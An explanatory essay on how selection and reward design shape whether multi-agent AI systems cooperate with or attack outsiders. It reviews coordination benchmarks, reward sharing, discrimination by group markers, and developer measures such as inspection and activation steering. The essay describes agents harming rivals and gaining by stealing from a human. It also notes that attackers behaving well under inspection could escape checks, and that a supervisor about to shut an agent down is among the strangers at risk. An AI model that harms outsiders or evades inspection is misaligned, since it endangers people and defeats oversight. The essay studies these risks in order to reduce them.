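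These methods struggled with a harder cooking game, Overcooked V2. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents trained with copies of themselves used signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with strangers, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish, and none of the methods tested solved the problem. A more recent specialised method, from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), encourages agents to attend to the same visible objects, which is close to pointing.

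General-purpose language models have since done far better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, but could test it only with copies of the program or partners it wrote itself. The table shows the published scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

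| Method | With its training partner or a copy | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. The models may have learned similar ideas about sensible play from their training data. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts.

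The result depended on the goal the researchers set. When they told models to maximise the score with copies of themselves, the more capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with strangers also grew. Greater ability therefore does not make agents more open to outsiders if training rewards only success within the team, as selection among teams of clones would.

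Publishing a description of a team's conventions can also help outsiders cooperate with it. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points when playing with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. The average rose to 20.25 when the model had a written description of those conventions, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together.

Good results in these games are weak evidence about hostility. As *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes, most research on unfamiliar teammates assumes that all the agents share one reward, so no agent could gain by harming another. When agents have different interests, incompatible conventions can lead to conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of groups that make inconsistent demands on a shared resource. If one team expects to split ten hours of computing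 time equally and the other expects eight hours because its job is larger, each may treat the other's claim as theft.

### Testing agents with strangers who have other aims

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests that include such conflicts, with 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Agents could practise each game among themselves, but in the tests they met "background" agents that the researchers had trained separately. These background agents were a minority in some scenarios and the majority in others.

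The researchers compared agents that learned from their own rewards with agents that shared rewards during training. Background agents earned more on average when they played with the reward-sharing agents, but the reward-sharing agents usually did worse themselves. In two games that required coordination, the reward-sharing agents did as well as the others in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had practised only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, however, only reward-sharing agents did significantly better than random.

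Melting Pot's measure of outsiders' earnings could help detect hostility, but low earnings alone would not prove it, because outsiders also earn less when agents refuse to help. A developer could rerun the game with idle agents in place of the tested ones. If outsiders earned more with the idle agents, the tested agents had made them worse off, either through hostile acts or by competing for the same resources. Counting attacks would help distinguish hostility from competition.

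### Changing which agents get copied

Training agents to work with strangers does not remove the advantage of attacking them when attacks lead to more copies of the attacker. To remove it, developers would have to change what selection rewards or block the behaviour another way. The evidence for these measures varies widely.

| Measure | Evidence on treatment of others |
|---|---|
| Fixed scoring | Attacks in a survival game, without selection between agents |
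| Scoring whole groups | Attacks within temporary groups, with selection |
| Reshuffling teams | Inferred from evolutionary models |
| Counting outsiders' welfare | Outsiders' earnings in Melting Pot, without selection |
| Sharing payoffs between teams | Cooperation with other teams, without selection |
| Individual records | Choice of partners and sharing of points, without selection |
| Human control of copying | Inferred from animal breeding |
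| Adjusting a model's internal activity | Hostile replies to written scenarios, without selection |
| Comparison population without selection | Used to study accuracy in arithmetic, not treatment of outsiders |

Copying every agent that reaches a fixed standard removes the advantage of pushing a rival down the rankings. But it does not discourage attacks that have no downside for the attacker. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) tested several reward schemes in a game where agents could kill one another. In one version, agents learned to avoid hurting opponents and had almost stopped killing them by the end of training. In another, with no clear incentive to compete, agents did not seek each other out but almost always attacked an opponent within range. Developers may therefore need to penalise harm as well as remove the reward for it.

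Language models may also be willing to harm rivals because of their earlier training. In an exchange in *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. The researchers call this envy, but the opponent had just made an aggressive move, so the response could also have been retaliation. A fixed standard would select against this behavior only if the lost points sometimes left an agent below the standard.

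The standard must also stay independent of the agents' scores. If a developer resets it each week to match the population's average, an agent can lower the next week's standard by damaging its rivals, so agents are again scored relative to one another. Setting the schedule of standards in advance avoids this, but if the standards are too easy, every agent passes and selection stops improving the agents.

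Reshuffling teams leaves agents without permanent opponents and makes groups more alike. But the evidence for reshuffling comes mainly from models, and in Choi and Bowles's model the warlike state persisted despite considerable movement between groups.

Mixing can also weaken cooperation, because cooperative agents no longer interact mainly with each other. In the Clean Up experiments by Wang and colleagues, individually selected reward networks did not help randomly mixed agents, but they produced high earnings when the program matched agents by how much they had recently cleaned. Shared reward networks scored by the group's total also produced high earnings, even with random mixing. Developers who reshuffle teams should therefore consider scoring some part of each agent, such as the reward network, by group results.

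### Counting other people's losses

A developer could add outsiders' welfare to an agent's score. Suppose an attack gains the agent 2 points and takes 5 from an outsider. If the developer gives the outsider's points a weight of w, the attack changes the agent's score by 2 − 5w. Attacking lowers the agent's score when w is above 0.4.

The weight given to outsiders has to affect which agents get copied, not just the reward they learn from. In population-based training, selection can change the reward itself, as it did with the Capture the Flag agents' reward tables. If copying depends only on an agent's own success, agents whose rewards give less weight to outsiders may spread. The method also protects outsiders only from losses that the developer measures. If the developer measures only a customer's account balance, an agent could still read the customer's private messages.

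Teams can also share payoffs with each other. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent the reward

ψ × own reward + φ × team's average + ω × everyone's average

where the three weights add up to 1. In one experiment, 25 agents in five teams played a prisoner's dilemma in which helping cost 1 and gave the partner 5. Agents rewarded only for their own results refused to help anyone, and those rewarded for everyone's results helped everyone. Agents rewarded only for their team's results helped their teammates, but almost all of them also learned to help outsiders. The researchers suggest that frequent rewards for helping teammates encouraged agents to help in general. This did not always happen, though. When they varied the cost of helping and the chance of meeting a teammate, team-focused agents learned to cooperate in only five of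 nine settings.

In Clean Up, six agents earned more when they gave some extra weight to their own rewards than when they shared everything. With full sharing, they earned an average of 230 each, because four cleaned and only two picked apples. With 20% of the weight on their own rewards, two cleaned, four picked, and the average rose to 306. Under full sharing, the extra cleaners had little reason to switch to picking, since they already received a share of every apple.

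Sharing payoffs among agents may also only move the boundary between insiders and outsiders. Suppose six agents share rewards equally and one takes 6 points from a human. Each agent gains 1 point, so all six benefit from the theft. The peace among the agents would resemble the peace within an ant supercolony, which ends at the colony's border. Including the human's loss in the average would remove the incentive to steal from the human, but the agents would still gain by taking from anyone left out.

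### Judging individuals by their own record

In the models of tags and reputation, agents discriminated less when they could remember individuals. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested this with agents that chose partners for a boat race. Some potential partners rowed well and others badly. Each had a colour, purple or teal, and a badge that identified it for the rest of the game. Colour predicted rowing skill to varying degrees during training, but was unrelated to skill in the tests.

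The researchers scored agents on whether they chose partners by colour or by conduct. An agent using only colour would score between 28 and 48, one choosing at random between −10 and 10, and one using only conduct between −48 and −28.

| Agent | Races per game | Score in first race | Score in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
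| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Memory and more races both reduced discrimination by colour, but even the best agents did not reliably choose partners by their behaviour. Access to individual records is therefore not enough if agents do not learn to use them. Discrimination rose roughly in line with how well colour had predicted rowing in training. Developers could reduce it by randomly reassigning team markers during training, so that a marker does not predict its bearer's behaviour.

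Recent language models use individual records better. In Chen's experiments, most models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider when group labels were hidden. But showing the labels moved GPT-4.1 from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5, and GPT-4o shifted in the same direction. Records therefore seem to work better without group labels. When Chen hid the labels and also gave individuals new names, favouritism almost disappeared on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, but the agents could no longer tell who had treated them well.

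### How openness invites exploitation

An agent that never discriminates is easy to exploit, as the Melting Pot results showed. Suppose an agent meets each stranger ten times. An agent that helps loses 1 point, and the other agent gains 3. Some strangers help at the first meeting and then copy what the agent did at the previous one, while the rest never help. The table shows the agent's average total per stranger.

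| Agent's rule | Half of strangers help back | One in ten helps back |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 5 | −7 |
| Help first, then copy the stranger | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Never help strangers | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The second rule does best in both cases. It discriminates by conduct rather than by group. Excluding all strangers does better only if fewer than about one in 18 strangers help back. Agents selected in such a hostile environment might learn to exclude outsiders for good reason, then keep doing so among people who would have cooperated.

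The second rule depends on recognising individuals. An exploiter that returns under a new name each time gets help at every meeting, and the agent loses 10 points instead of 1. Permanent identities would prevent this, but they would also make it easier to single out members of a rival team. Developers could limit the damage by letting strangers start with small exchanges and earn access to larger ones, though this would still exclude newcomers to some extent. In this example, the agent can also protect itself by refusing further help, without retaliating.

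### Looking for hostility that nobody scored

Developers who control copying can delete attackers even when attacks raise their scores. The larger the advantage from attacking, the more often developers must inspect agents. If attackers leave 10% more copies than other agents, their share falls only if the developer catches more than 9% of them each round. If they leave 50% more, the developer must catch more than a third. Attackers that behave well under inspection would still escape, so checking outward behaviour may not be enough.

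A model's internal activity might provide another check on hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues compared a language model's internal activity when it gave hostile and non-hostile responses to members of another group. Subtracting the difference from the model's activity in new scenarios lowered average hostility from 1.63 to 1.40 on a five-point scale, and adding it made responses more hostile. The reduction was small, partly because the responses were already mild. The study tested hostility directly, but only in answers to written scenarios. Selection might also produce harmful behaviour that does not depend on this difference in activity.

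A developer could test whether selection is making agents more hostile by adding a control population without selection, as in the simulated market, and having both populations meet the same strangers. The developer would need several populations of each kind, because a variant that spreads early by luck can make a single run misleading.

The choice of strangers matters as much as the number of runs. The strangers should include people without a team marker, such as a bystander using the same server or a supervisor about to shut an agent down. The Capture the Flag tests left such people out.
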